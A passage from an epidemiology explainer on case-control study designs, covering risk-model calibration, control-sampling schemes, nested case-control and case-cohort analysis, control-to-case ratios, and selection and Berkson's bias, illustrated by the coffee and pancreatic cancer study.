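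Other teams have re-estimated the relative risks too. Zhang's manual includes versions for African-American women and for Hispanic women born in and outside the United States. Each version has its own incidence rates, and some have fewer predictors. *Assessing risk of breast cancer in an ethnically South-East Asia population* describes a model refitted to 439 cases and 1,198 controls. The terms for combinations of predictors were unstable in such a small sample, so the final model kept only age at menarche, age at first birth and family history.

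*Prospective validation of the NCI Breast Cancer Risk Assessment Tool (Gail Model)* (December 2018) tested the tool on 40,000 Australian women. The tool predicted 612 cancers and 564 occurred, a predicted-to-observed ratio of 1.09. The error was much larger in the tenth of women with the highest predicted risks, for whom the tool predicted 65% too many cancers. These women are the most likely to be offered preventive treatment.

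Using Catalan incidence rates, Arrospide and colleagues expected 124 cancers in five years and observed 107, so the model was reasonably well calibrated. But it was poor at distinguishing women who developed cancer from those who did not. Their average predicted risks were 1.00% and 0.92%, respectively, and the AUC was 0.56. Outside incidence rates can correct the overall level of predicted risk, but the model needs stronger predictors to distinguish these women better.

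### iCARE and uncertain rates

*iCARE* (Pal Choudhury, Maas and colleagues, 2020) describes an R package that does this kind of calculation for any disease. The user supplies relative risks, incidence rates by age, risk-factor data for people who represent the population and, optionally, death rates from other causes. The relative risks can come from a case-control study and the incidence rates from a national registry, so the user can replace either without re-estimating the other.

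iCARE estimates the baseline rate by dividing the population's rate by the average relative risk in the representative data set, rather than by using Bruzzi's formula. This first estimate needs refining because people at high risk tend to develop the disease earlier, which lowers the average relative risk among those still at risk. The program recalculates the average at each age and repeats the process until it has a more exact baseline rate. If a person's record lacks a predictor, the program fills in values from people in the data set with similar scores on the other predictors and averages the resulting risks.

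To calculate confidence intervals, Pal Choudhury and colleagues resampled the relative risks and the representative data set but treated the incidence and death rates as exact. Darabi, Czene and colleagues (2012) made the same assumption about Swedish registry rates in *Breast cancer risk prediction and individualised screening based on common genetic variation*. The assumption is reasonable for random error in a large registry, but it ignores the error that arises when the registry covers a different decade or a different population of women from the one being studied. That error was much larger in the validation studies.

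An analyst who doubts the outside rate can report a range instead. King and Zeng showed how to do this when the population's share of events, τ, is known only to lie between two bounds. Absolute risk always rises with τ, so the bounds on τ give the bounds on the risk. If the share of people with a bleed in the painkiller register could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.2%, a user's risk would be between 0.125% and 0.50%. The risk ratio would change only from 4.00 to 3.99. To allow for sampling error as well, the analyst can calculate a confidence interval at each bound and keep the lowest and highest limits.

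The difference between two risks does not always rise with τ. It is zero when nobody has the event and again when everybody does. With an odds ratio of 4, it is largest when the two risks are one third and two thirds. For a rare outcome, the bounds on τ still give the smallest and largest differences, but for a common one the analyst must also check the values in between.

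## One cohort and three ways of drawing controls

Doll and Hill's odds ratio can stand in for a risk ratio because lung cancer is rare. When an outcome is common, what a case-control study estimates depends on whom the investigators pick as controls. *Collapsibility in case-control studies* shows this with an invented cohort of 40,000 people, half of them exposed, followed for up to ten years:

| | Exposed | Unexposed |
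|---|---|---|
| Cases | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Still well at the end | 14,000 | 17,000 |
| Everyone at the start | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Person-years at risk | 170,000 | 185,000 |

People who fall ill do so halfway through on average, so each case contributes five person-years and everyone else contributes ten. The exposed have twice as many cases as the unexposed, so any ratio measure is 2 multiplied by the unexposed denominator and divided by the exposed one:

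$$\text{OR}=2\times\frac{17{,}000}{14{,}000}=2.43\qquad \text{RR}=2\times\frac{20{,}000}{20{,}000}=2.00\qquad \text{rate ratio}=2\times\frac{185{,}000}{170{,}000}=2.18$$

A case-control study does not count these denominators. It samples from one of them to learn how exposure divides it. If the investigators take all 9,000 cases and 9,000 controls, they should expect the following:

| Controls drawn from | Exposed controls | Unexposed controls | Odds ratio in the study | Matches the cohort's |
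|---|---|---|---|---|
| People still well at the end (*cumulative sampling*) | 4,065 | 4,935 | 2.43 | Odds ratio |
| Everyone at the start (*case-base sampling*) | 4,500 | 4,500 | 2.00 | Risk ratio |
| Person-time (*density sampling*) | 4,310 | 4,690 | 2.18 | Rate ratio |

In density sampling, a person's chance of selection is proportional to the time they spend at risk. Someone who falls ill in year eight can be a control in year three.

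All three studies calculate an odds ratio in the same way, but only cumulative sampling estimates the cohort's odds ratio. That odds ratio is close to the risk ratio only when the disease is rare, and here 22.5% of people fall ill. Case-base sampling gives the risk ratio, and density sampling can give the rate ratio, however common the disease is. But the rate ratio is also close to the risk ratio only when the disease is rare. If the disease were as rare as the bleeds in the painkiller register, the three results would be nearly equal.

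Even when a disease is rare, the odds ratio can be far from the rate ratio if the exposure affects how long people live. Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 develops a disease each year, whether or not they carry a certain gene, but that carriers live through only 10 years of a 20-year study on average, while everyone else lives through all 20. There will be about 100 cases among 10,000 carriers and about 200 among 10,000 non-carriers. The rate ratio is 1, but if controls are drawn from everyone who never had the disease, living or dead, the odds ratio is 0.49.

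Waltoft, Pedersen and colleagues (2015) simulated this problem for genetic studies in *The importance of distinguishing between the odds ratio and the incidence rate*. They followed 10,000 simulated people from birth to age 90. When a variant shortened life, the odds ratio calculated with controls who never fell ill was too low. In some simulations it was below 1 even though the variant raised the rate of disease by 10%. Controls drawn from people who were alive and free of the disease at the age when each case fell ill gave the correct rate ratio. The two designs agreed only when the disease was rare and the variant had no effect on survival.

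### When exposure changes during the study

Density sampling has its own conditions, which concern the *hazard*, the rate of the outcome at a given moment among people still at risk. They also concern the *hazard ratio*, the hazard of the exposed divided by that of the unexposed. Kerr and colleagues examined the subject after a review of their study of Covid-19 vaccination. Some of them had believed that drawing controls from people at risk when each case occurred was enough to make the odds ratio a rate ratio.

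They calculated what happens over three weeks as unexposed people become exposed, for example through a vaccination programme. A *matched* odds ratio compares each case only with controls drawn at the same moment, while an *unmatched* one pools all cases and controls. Where the table lists new exposure, unexposed people become exposed at a rate of 0.1 per person-week in the first and third weeks and 0.5 in the second.

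| Hazard ratio | New exposure | Rate ratio | Matched odds ratio | Unmatched odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 2.5 | No | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Constant at 2.5 | Yes | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.31 |
| Doubles each week, from 1.25 to 5 | No | 2.83 | 2.84 | 2.85 |
| Doubles each week, from 1.25 to 5 | Yes | 3.34 | 3.02 | 2.61 |

If the hazard ratio is constant, the matched odds ratio equals the rate ratio. The unmatched odds ratio equals the rate ratio only if the share of people exposed also stays constant, and otherwise it is too close to 1.

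The three measures differ when both the hazard ratio and the share exposed change. Many more people are exposed by the third week, when the hazard ratio is 5, so that week contributes much of the exposed person-time and raises the rate ratio to 3.34. The matched odds ratio is also an average of the weekly hazard ratios, but it weights each week by the number of pairs in which only the control was exposed. That number grows less steeply than exposed person-time, so the third week has less weight than it does in the rate ratio.

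Kerr and colleagues used large changes and did not consider the resulting gaps dramatic. They recommend that researchers who report an odds ratio as a rate ratio should state their assumption that either the hazard ratio or the share exposed is constant.

### Non-collapsibility

The invented cohort of 40,000 has equal numbers of men and women, and half of each sex is exposed. The ratios for each sex, and the averages after adjusting for sex, are:

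| | Men | Women | Everyone, unadjusted | Adjusted for sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio | 2.67 | 2.25 | 2.43 | 2.50 |
| Risk ratio | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Rate ratio | 2.25 | 2.11 | 2.18 | 2.20 |

*Confounding* arises when another cause of the disease is more common among the exposed than among the unexposed. Men have twice the risk that women do, but sex cannot confound the comparison because the exposed and unexposed groups start with the same proportion of men. Adjusting for sex still moves the odds ratio from 2.43 to 2.50. Statisticians call a measure *non-collapsible* if adjustment can change it without any confounding.

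The balance disappears as people fall ill. Exposed men have the highest risk, so they leave the healthy group fastest. At the end, men make up 43% of the exposed people who are still well but 47% of the unexposed. The odds ratio uses the numbers of people who are still well as its denominators. The rate ratio is less affected because cases contribute person-time before they fall ill. The risk ratio counts everyone at the start, so its denominators do not change.

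The odds ratios for men and women differ in this cohort, which makes it harder to see what adjustment does. Another invented population has the same odds ratio for both:

| | Risk if exposed | Risk if unexposed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% | 50% | 4.00 |
| Women | 50% | 20% | 4.00 |
| Everyone, half men and half women | 65% | 35% | 3.45 |

The odds ratio is 4 for men and 4 for women, but 3.45 for everyone together. Neither figure is biased, because the 3.45 measures the effect of exposure on the odds calculated from the average risk, not on a man's or a woman's odds.

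This matters for logistic regression because analysts often decide what to adjust for by checking whether the estimate changes. Here, adding sex to the model would raise the exposure slope from 1.24 to 1.39, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that sex was a confounder. One way to avoid this is to use the fitted model to calculate risks, average them over the population, and report the ratio of the averages.

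Sampling by outcome leaves the odds ratio for men, for women and for everyone as it was in the cohort, so the gap between them is no larger in a case-control study. According to *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, many epidemiologists expect severe non-collapsibility because half the people in such a study may be cases, which puts the odds in the sample near 1. If every odds in the second example were divided by 1,000, the unadjusted odds ratio would be 3.997 instead of 3.45, and it would still be 3.997 in an enriched sample. If the disease is common, the gap depends on how the investigators drew the controls. It is absent with case-base sampling, small with density sampling and largest with cumulative sampling.

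Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2022), in *Identification of causal effects in case-control studies*, reach a related result for studies that must adjust for confounders. Under their assumptions, a study whose controls were still well at the end can identify the odds ratio among people with the same values of the confounders, but not the odds ratio for the whole population. This problem is approximately solved when the outcome is rare, because the population's odds ratio is then close to its risk ratio.

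### Nested case-control studies

Investigators often have a real cohort with stored blood samples or electronic medical records, but cannot afford to measure the exposure in everyone. In a *nested case-control study*, they draw a few controls for each case from the cohort members still at risk when the case occurs. The case and all the members still at risk at that moment form the *risk set*.

The analysis starts from the *Cox model*, in which a person with exposure x has the hazard

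$$h(t)=h_0(t)\,e^{\beta x}$$

The baseline hazard h₀(t) can take any shape, and e^β is the hazard ratio for a one-unit increase in x. If a case occurs, the probability that it happened to person i rather than to someone else in the risk set Rᵢ is person i's hazard divided by the sum of everyone's. The baseline hazard cancels. Multiplying over all the cases gives the *partial likelihood* for the full cohort:

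$$L(\beta)=\prod_{i\,\in\,\text{cases}}\frac{e^{\beta x_i}}{\sum_{j\in R_i}e^{\beta x_j}}$$

A nested study replaces each risk set with the sampled set R̃ᵢ, which contains the case and its controls:

$$L_{\text{nested}}(\beta)=\prod_{i\,\in\,\text{cases}}\frac{e^{\beta x_i}}{\sum_{j\in\tilde R_i}e^{\beta x_j}}$$

Suppose an exposed case has four controls, one of them exposed. If the hazard ratio is θ, the case contributes θ/(2θ + 3), which is 0.20 if exposure makes no difference and 0.36 if it quadruples the hazard. The replacement is valid because the investigators would have been equally likely to end up with these five people whichever of them had been the case, so the probability of drawing the set cancels, as the baseline hazard does. Software for conditional logistic regression, the usual method for matched data, maximizes the same expression.

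People who later fall ill must remain eligible as controls until they fall ill. *Application of the matched nested case-control design to the secondary analysis*, which describes a study of bowel disease in newborn babies, kept babies who later became cases among its controls because excluding them can bias the estimate. In the cohort of 40,000, excluding future cases would leave only people still well at the end as controls and would raise the estimate from 2.18 to 2.43.

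Doyle, While and colleagues (2016), in *Suicide risk in primary care patients diagnosed with a personality disorder*, used this design with the electronic records of English general practices. They identified 2,384 patients who died by suicide between 2002 and 2011. For each, they sought 20 living patients of the same age and sex at the same practice, and found 46,899 in all.

| | Suicides | Controls | Matched odds ratio (95% interval) |
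|---|---|---|---|
| No recorded mental illness | 887 | 33,636 | 1.00 |
| Other mental illness | 1,387 | 13,027 | 4.47 (4.08 to 4.89) |
| Personality disorder | 110 | 236 | 19.79 (15.55 to 25.18) |

The odds ratio for personality disorder is 17.7 when calculated from the raw counts, ignoring the matching. Doyle and colleagues interpret their estimate of 19.79 as a hazard ratio because of how they drew the controls. It is questionable to assume that the hazard ratio is constant here, because the odds ratio was 33 at ages 16 to 29 and 9 at ages 60 and over. The overall figure is therefore an average that would differ in a population with a different mix of ages.

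### Case-cohort studies

Nested studies need a new set of controls for every outcome. In 1986 Ross Prentice set out the *case-cohort* design, in which investigators draw one random *subcohort* at the start, without knowing who will fall ill, and later add every case that occurs outside it. The sampling is the same as in the case-base design. According to *A Regression-Based Method for Estimating Risks and Relative Risks in Case-Base Studies*, the difference is that a case-cohort study follows people over time and uses the dates of their events.

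A large example is EPIC-InterAct, a study of the causes of type 2 diabetes in 340,234 people from eight European countries. *The EPIC-InterAct Study* reports a subcohort of 16,154 people after exclusions and 12,403 verified cases, with 778 people in both groups. The investigators therefore needed to measure 27,779 people, or 8% of the cohort. Cases are 45% of the people measured but less than 4% of the cohort.

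If an analyst treated all 27,779 people as an ordinary cohort, the risk sets would contain far too many people who were about to develop diabetes, and therefore too many exposed people, so the hazard ratio would be too close to 1. In a rough calculation with the cohort of 40,000, comparing the 9,000 cases with a pool of those same cases and 9,000 base controls would reduce the odds ratio from 2.00 to 1.43.

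Prentice's solution was to count a case from outside the subcohort only at the moment of its event. If Sᵢ is the set of other subcohort members still at risk when case i occurs, the likelihood becomes

$$L_{\text{case-cohort}}(\beta)=\prod_{i\,\in\,\text{cases}}\frac{e^{\beta x_i}}{e^{\beta x_i}+\sum_{j\in S_i}w_j\,e^{\beta x_j}}$$

This is a *pseudolikelihood* because its factors are not exact conditional probabilities. In Prentice's version, every weight wⱼ is 1. The subcohort is much smaller than the cohort but has the same mix of exposures, so the missing scaling factor has almost no effect on β.

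Other versions weight the subcohort back up to the size of the cohort. Kulathinal, Karvanen and colleagues (2007), in *Case-cohort design in practice*, compare the main choices:

| Person | Prentice | Barlow | Kalbfleisch and Lawless |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the subcohort, never a case | 1 | 1/sampling fraction | 1/selection probability |
| In the subcohort, before becoming a case | 1 | 1/sampling fraction | 1 |
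| Outside the subcohort, before becoming a case | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Any case, at the moment of the event | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In EPIC-InterAct the average Barlow weight would be about 20, because the investigators originally selected 4.9% of the cohort as the subcohort. An earlier version of Barlow's method recalculates the weight at each event, dividing the number of cohort members still at risk by the number of subcohort members still at risk. Kalbfleisch and Lawless's weights also use the future cases outside the subcohort, whose exposures the investigators have measured anyway. Each future case gets a weight of 1 because the study includes every case.

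The choice of weights usually matters little. *A method making fewer assumptions gave the most reliable estimates* (Jones, Sweeting and colleagues, 2015) cites simulations in which the estimates differed little if under 10% of the cohort became cases, and negligibly if under 1% did. Allowing for how EPIC-InterAct had drawn its subcohort mattered more. The sampling fraction ranged from 2.6% to 10.5% across centres because the investigators had set it slightly above the local prevalence of diabetes. In artificial data with a true hazard ratio of 1.5, a model that ignored the centres gave confidence intervals that excluded 1.5. Fitting a separate model in each centre and averaging the results was reliable in every data set tested.

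### Variances in a case-cohort study

The usual standard errors from a Cox model are wrong for case-cohort data because the formula treats the sampled risk sets as complete and ignores the error from sampling the subcohort. The same subcohort members appear in one denominator after another, so if the subcohort happens to contain too many exposed people, every factor in the pseudolikelihood is off in the same direction.

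Analysts therefore use a robust variance, which common statistical packages can calculate. Barlow showed that it is equivalent to a jackknife, which removes each person in turn and sums the squares of the resulting changes in the estimate of β.

Kulathinal and colleagues tested the method on data from MORGAM, a European study of heart disease and stroke. They took 2,074 men, of whom 107 had developed heart disease, and repeatedly simulated a gene carried by 20% of them that raised the log hazard by 0.6. Each subcohort had 208 men. Some subcohorts were simple random samples, while others favoured older men so that their ages resembled those of the cases. With Prentice's weights, 5,000 repetitions gave these results:

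| Data used | Average estimate | Actual standard deviation | Average standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cohort | 0.613 | 0.226 | 0.218 | 79% |
| Cases and a random subcohort | 0.670 | 0.393 | 0.337 | 51% |
| Cases and an age-weighted subcohort | 0.634 | 0.309 | 0.287 | 59% |

*Power* is the probability of detecting the gene's effect at the 5% significance level. The robust standard errors were too small, especially with a random subcohort, and the estimates were slightly too large. Kulathinal and colleagues expect both errors to disappear in larger samples. MORGAM pools several cohorts, so its actual analyses would have more than 107 cases.

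### Choosing between the designs

For a single outcome, a nested study often yields more information per measurement because it draws every control from the people who were at risk when a case occurred. A random subcohort includes many young people who provide little information about cases in old age, though age-weighting made up much of the difference in the MORGAM simulation. *Nested case–control sampling without replacement* (Shin and Saegusa, 2024) extends a method by Samuelsen for analyzing nested studies, which gives each control a weight based on its chance of ever being selected. Each control then contributes to the risk sets of many cases, and the method outperforms the partial likelihood.

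The case-cohort design saves measurements when a study has several outcomes, because the same subcohort can serve as the comparison group for each. MORGAM made its subcohort twice the number of heart disease or stroke cases, whichever was larger, and could use it for both diseases and for deaths. Researchers have kept using the EPIC-InterAct subcohort to study new exposures, including blood fatty acids in *Interaction between plasma phospholipid odd-chain fatty acids and GAD65 autoantibodies* (2023) and compounds formed in cooked food in *Higher intake of dietary dicarbonyl compounds is associated with lower incidence* (2026). *Multi-Omics for Mothers and Infants (MOMI) Consortium* (2026) describes a project that combines the two designs, comparing cases of stillbirth, pre-eclampsia and other pregnancy outcomes with a shared subcohort but drawing matched controls for some specialized laboratory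 tests.

The nested design can be the better choice when a study uses stored blood samples. Some substances in blood break down in the freezer, and laboratories change their equipment and reagents. If a laboratory tests the subcohort in one year and new cases five years later, the cases may have different readings for reasons unrelated to the disease. In a nested study, researchers can match each control to its case on the date of the blood sample and test them together. Jones and colleagues mention such *batch effects* as a possible problem when a subcohort is used to study several outcomes. They matter less in genetic studies such as MORGAM, because inherited genes do not change with age.

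To estimate absolute risk, an analyst needs to know how many people each sampled person represents. A case-cohort study has this information in its sampling fractions. At each event, the baseline hazard increases by one over the weighted sum of e^{βx} among the people at risk. Adding these increments up to time t gives H₀(t), and the absolute risk by then, if nobody dies of anything else, is

$$1-\exp\left\{-H_0(t)\,e^{\beta x}\right\}$$

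Prentice's weights of 1 are enough for estimating the hazard ratio, but they would make the baseline hazard far too high in this calculation. The analyst must also allow for any missing cases. EPIC-InterAct left 2,577 randomly chosen people out of its Danish case group for logistical reasons, so counting only the remaining cases would understate the risk in Denmark.

A nested case-control study can be used to estimate absolute risk because it comes from a cohort whose size is known. Doyle and colleagues wrote that no case-control study can do this, which is true if the analyst has only the sampled records. If 10,000 people are at risk when a case occurs and the sampled set contains five, each represents 2,000. An analyst who has kept these counts can estimate the baseline hazard much as in a case-cohort study. For the suicide study, this would mean going back to the practices' records and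 counting the patients of each age and sex on the date of each death.

In a case-base study without event dates, researchers can estimate the overall risk from the control sample, because it includes people who later became cases. A sample of 9,000 from the cohort of 40,000 should include about 2,025 such people, or 22.5% of the sample. The estimate is much less precise for a rare outcome, because the control sample includes few cases or none.

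### How many controls per case

Suppose that a study has n cases and M controls per case, and that exposure has no effect, so that a share p of both groups is exposed. The variance of the log odds ratio is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n\,p(1-p)}+\frac{1}{Mn\,p(1-p)}=\frac{1}{n\,p(1-p)}\left(1+\frac1M\right)$$

With unlimited controls, only the first term on the left would remain. The *efficiency* of a study with M controls per case is that smallest possible variance divided by the actual one, which is M/(M + 1):

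| Controls per case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 50% | 67% | 75% | 80% | 83% | 91% | 95% |

A second control per case reduces the variance by 25%, while a fifth reduces it by 4%. Adding controls does not change the cases' own contribution to the variance. Investigators who pay for each measurement therefore usually stop at four or five controls per case.

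The formula assumes that cases and controls are equally likely to be exposed. If an exposure is rare and has a strong effect, a smaller share of controls than cases is exposed, and adding controls keeps improving precision at higher control-to-case ratios. In the suicide study, 236 controls and 110 cases had a personality disorder. With four controls per case, only about 48 controls would have had one, and the variance of the log odds ratio, ignoring the matching, would have been 2.2 times as large. Under the M/(M + 1) rule, it would have been only 1.19 times as large. Doyle and colleagues could also add controls with very little effort, because the diagnoses were already in the database.

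Strict significance thresholds are another reason to use more controls. Katki, Berndt and colleagues (2023) point out in *Increase in power by obtaining 10 or more controls per case* that the usual advice to stop at four assumes a threshold of 0.05. Genetic studies that test millions of variants use much smaller thresholds. For a study with 80% power at four controls per case, the formula above gives 85% power at ten controls per case if the threshold is 0.05, and 90% if it is 0.00000005.

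Studies of *interaction*, where one exposure changes the effect of another, also need more controls because they divide the sample into smaller groups. In one set of calculations in *Selecting Controls for Assessing Interaction in Nested Case-control Studies*, one unmatched control per case gave 28% of the full cohort's efficiency rather than 50%, and three matched controls gave 68%. *Counter-matching* uses a cheap measurement of exposure to fix the number of exposed and unexposed people in each sampled set, including the case. With three controls per case, it gave 85%. Reaching the same efficiency would have taken about eight ordinary matched controls or well over ten unmatched ones.

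## Coffee and pancreatic cancer, and the choice of controls

Adding controls makes an estimate more precise, but the estimate can still be wrong if the controls differ in exposure from the population that produced the cases. This probably happened in *Coffee and Cancer of the Pancreas* (1981), for which MacMahon, Yen and colleagues questioned 369 patients with pancreatic cancer and 644 other hospital patients. After adjustment for smoking, the estimated risk for people who drank up to two cups of coffee a day was 1.8 times that for people who drank none (95% interval 1.0 to 3.0). For people who drank three or more cups, it was 2.7 times as high (1.6 to 4.7).

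Pancreatic cancer was killing about 20,000 Americans a year, and MacMahon's team estimated that coffee might account for as much as half of all cases. They also wrote that other data were needed before anyone took a causal link seriously. MacMahon, who had stopped drinking coffee himself, said in The Epi Monitor's interview *Coffee and Pancreatic Cancer* that he had thought about the results for two years before publishing them.

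### Who the controls were

The controls were in the same 11 hospitals in Boston and Rhode Island at the same time as the cases, mostly under the care of the same doctors. Doctors who treat pancreatic cancer also treat many people with ulcers, colitis and other digestive illnesses. Such patients often cut down on coffee because it upsets them or because a doctor advises it. A 1991 review by IARC, which counts 643 controls rather than 644, gives their diagnoses:

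| Reason for being in hospital | Controls |
|---|---|
| Digestive disease other than cancer | 117 |
| Digestive cancer | 115 |
| Cancer elsewhere | 157 |
| Other disease | 254 |

The 232 digestive patients made up 36% of the group. MacMahon conceded that his team had missed this point before publication. When they left these patients out, the association weakened but did not disappear.

MacMahon had two defences. First, the interviewers had asked about coffee drinking before the patient's current illness began. This deals with patients who gave up coffee a month before admission, but does less for those who had avoided it for years because of a bad stomach. Second, he suggested that digestive patients might be the better controls because pancreatic cancer also starts with digestive symptoms. But controls have to resemble the population that produced the cases, not the cases themselves. His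 suggestion works only if early symptoms had reduced the cases' reported coffee drinking by about as much as illness had reduced the controls'.

A letter published under the same title, *Coffee and Cancer of the Pancreas* (1981), also objected that the investigators had excluded controls whose diseases were related to smoking or alcohol. Heavy smokers tend to drink a lot of coffee, so the exclusion would also have removed heavy coffee drinkers. Adjusting for smoking compares people who smoke similar amounts, so it should undo most of this effect if the smoking histories are accurate.

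### The selection-bias formula

When selection depends on exposure as well as outcome, there are four sampling fractions instead of two. Let s₁₁ be the share of exposed cases who enter the study, s₁₀ the share of unexposed cases, s₀₁ the share of exposed non-cases and s₀₀ the share of unexposed non-cases. Sampling multiplies each cell of the population's table by its own fraction, so

$$\text{OR}_{\text{observed}}=\text{OR}_{\text{true}}\times\frac{s_{11}\,s_{00}}{s_{10}\,s_{01}}$$

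If selection depends only on the outcome, s₁₁ equals s₁₀, s₀₁ equals s₀₀, and the fraction is 1. *Selection bias* is the error that arises when it is not. Take an invented population in which coffee is harmless and 80% of people drink it. The investigators find every case, but coffee drinkers are half as likely as other people to become controls:

| | Cases | Non-cases in the population | Chance of selection | Controls |
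|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee drinkers | 320 | 800,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 400 |
| Non-drinkers | 80 | 200,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 200 |

The odds ratio is 1 in the population but 2 in the study, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.7. With a hundred times as many cases and controls, the interval would narrow to 1.94 to 2.06, still centered on the wrong value.

The intercept correction cannot help either. With x equal to 1 for coffee drinkers and 0 for others, the log-odds in the sample are

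$$\beta_0+\ln\frac{s_{10}}{s_{00}}+\left[\beta_1+\ln\frac{s_{11}\,s_{00}}{s_{10}\,s_{01}}\right]x$$

Knowing how common pancreatic cancer is allows an analyst to correct the intercept but does not remove the error in the slope, which here is ln 2, or 0.69. To remove that error, the analyst needs to know how much coffee the source population drinks, which the controls were supposed to show.

### How much could digestive patients explain?

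An analyst who does not know the selection fractions can still use a simple *bias analysis* to calculate how uneven they would have to be to produce the result. If the choice of controls entirely explained the relative risk of 2.7, people who drank three or more cups a day would have been only 37% as likely as non-drinkers to become controls. To bring the lower confidence limit of 1.6 down to 1, they would have to have been 63% as likely.

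The diagnoses make a more specific calculation possible. Suppose that coffee is harmless and that 93% of the source population drinks it, which was the share among hospital controls in an American study by Lin and Kessler from the 1970s. Suppose also that the 411 controls without digestive disease drank coffee as often as the source population. The odds ratio for drinking any coffee then depends on the digestive patients:

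| Digestive patients who drink coffee | Odds ratio in the study |
|---|---|
| 93% | 1.0 |
| 86% | 1.4 |
| 80% | 1.8 |
| 69% | 2.5 |

MacMahon's team found relative risks of 2.6 for men and 2.3 for women who drank any coffee. For digestive patients in the control group to account for this alone, nearly a third of them would have to drink no coffee, compared with 7% of everyone else. That seems high, and MacMahon reported that part of the association remained when these patients were excluded. The usual explanation of the study's error, that digestive patients biased the control group, is therefore probably incomplete. Chance, imprecise adjustment for smoking, or unusual coffee drinking among the other hospital patients may also have contributed.

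### The study-base principle and its companions

In 1992 Sholom Wacholder and colleagues at the US National Cancer Institute set out principles for choosing controls. Under the *study-base principle*, cases and controls must come from the same source population, and the exposure must be as common among the controls as it is in that population. For the coffee study, the source population was everyone who would have gone to those doctors in those hospitals if they had developed pancreatic cancer. The controls belonged to it, since they were already seeing those doctors there. But the investigators found them through their illnesses, so people with digestive trouble were much more likely to be selected than other members of the population.

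Penning de Vries and Groenwold state the condition formally for controls who are free of the disease at the end of a study. Among disease-free people who share the same background characteristics, the chance of being selected as a control must not depend on exposure. If earlier digestive illness counted as one of those characteristics, an analyst could compare cases and controls with the same digestive history. This would require collecting that history for every case and having enough controls without digestive trouble for the comparison.

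Under Wacholder and colleagues' *deconfounding* principle, other causes of the disease should not distort the comparison. MacMahon's team adjusted for smoking, and the association hardly changed. But in Wynder and colleagues' 1983 American study of 275 cases and 7,994 hospital controls, the same adjustment lowered the relative risk for five or more cups from 1.4 to 1.0 in men and from 1.2 to 1.0 in women.

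The *comparable accuracy* principle requires that any errors in measuring exposure be similar for cases and controls. The coffee study did well on this principle because the same physician interviewed each case and its control in person. But interviewing in person meant reaching only patients who were alive, still in hospital and well enough to talk. The interviewers reached 63% of the eligible cases and 58% of the eligible controls. They missed 12% of the controls because of early discharge, but only 6% of the cases.

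Wacholder and colleagues also recognized that time and money limit how far investigators can follow the other principles. Hospital patients are cheap to find and usually willing to talk, which was much of their appeal as controls in 1981.

### Berkson's bias

Hospital controls can mislead even if nobody changes their habits because of illness. Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, showed in 1946 that two unrelated conditions can appear related among hospital patients if each can put a person in hospital. The example below uses an invented population of 100,000, with diabetes as the exposure and gallbladder disease as the outcome. Diabetes sends 10% of the people who have it to hospital, gallbladder disease sends 50% of those who have it, and other causes send 2% of the whole population.

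| | Population | Chance of being in hospital | In hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder disease and diabetes | 100 | 55.9% | 56 |
| Gallbladder disease only | 900 | 51.0% | 459 |
| Diabetes only | 9,900 | 11.8% | 1,168 |
| Neither | 89,100 | 2.0% | 1,782 |

In the population, 10% of people have diabetes whether or not they have gallbladder disease, so the odds ratio is 1. Among hospital patients the odds ratio is 0.19, so diabetes appears to protect against gallbladder disease. This happens because diabetes makes a hospital stay about six times as likely for people without gallbladder disease, so 40% of the potential controls are diabetic. People with gallbladder disease already have a good chance of being admitted, and diabetes raises it only slightly.

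The formula also gives (0.559 × 0.020)/(0.510 × 0.118) = 0.19. Smoking can cause the same kind of bias as diabetes does here. It puts people in hospital with heart and lung disease, so smokers are too common among hospital controls and the odds ratio for lung cancer is too low. In the coffee study, coffee drinkers were too rare among the controls, so the odds ratio was too high. Studies that select people through a medical test have a related problem, because the reasons for seeking the test can depend on the exposure.

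### Where else to find controls

*Population controls* come from a register, an electoral roll or randomly dialled telephone numbers. They represent the source population well if that population lives in a defined area and most people agree to take part. Gold and colleagues tried random dialling in Baltimore for a study published in 1985. They made 37,033 calls to 20,706 numbers to find about 200 controls, and only about half the eligible people took part. If coffee drinkers are more willing than others to talk to an interviewer, or more often at home, the controls will include too many of them. MacMahon also expected many refusals, and added that an interview at home differs from one in a hospital.

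*Neighbourhood controls* live near the cases, so investigators need no list of the population. Neighbours often have similar incomes and habits, which can reduce confounding. But a neighbour might go to a different hospital if they fell ill, and then would not belong to the source population of a hospital study. Mack and colleagues avoided this difficulty in 1986 by looking for cases throughout Los Angeles County. Their study's weakness was the accuracy of its data, because many of the patients had died and only about a quarter of the interviews about cases were with the patients themselves. Most of the others were with husbands or wives, who may not know how much coffee someone drank at work.

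*Friend controls* are friends whom the cases name. They usually agree to take part, but sociable people are more likely to be named because they have more friends. Friends also tend to share habits. A case who meets friends over coffee will name coffee drinkers, which would make coffee drinking too common among the controls and hide a real effect. Investigators who match friends or neighbours to individual cases must also allow for the matching in the analysis.

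Hospital controls are still attractive because they tend to recall their habits in circumstances similar to those of the cases. Their error depends on which diseases the investigators admit. As a precaution, investigators can choose patients with many different diagnoses and exclude any illness linked to the exposure. La Vecchia and colleagues did this in northern Italy, using 605 patients with injuries and other acute conditions as controls. After adjustment, the relative risk of pancreatic cancer was 1.7 for people who drank one or two cups of coffee a day but 1.1 for those who drank five or more.

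IARC's review makes it possible to compare several kinds of control at the highest level of coffee drinking, five or more cups a day:

| Study | Controls | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Norell and colleagues, Sweden | Hernia patients | 1.9 |
| | Population | 1.0 |
| Gold and colleagues, women | Hospital patients | 2.1 |
| | Random dialling | 2.9 |
| Gold and colleagues, men | Hospital patients | 1.0 |
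| | Random dialling | 1.3 |
| Mack and colleagues | Neighbours | 1.6 |
| Wynder and colleagues, 1983 | Hospital patients | 1.0 |

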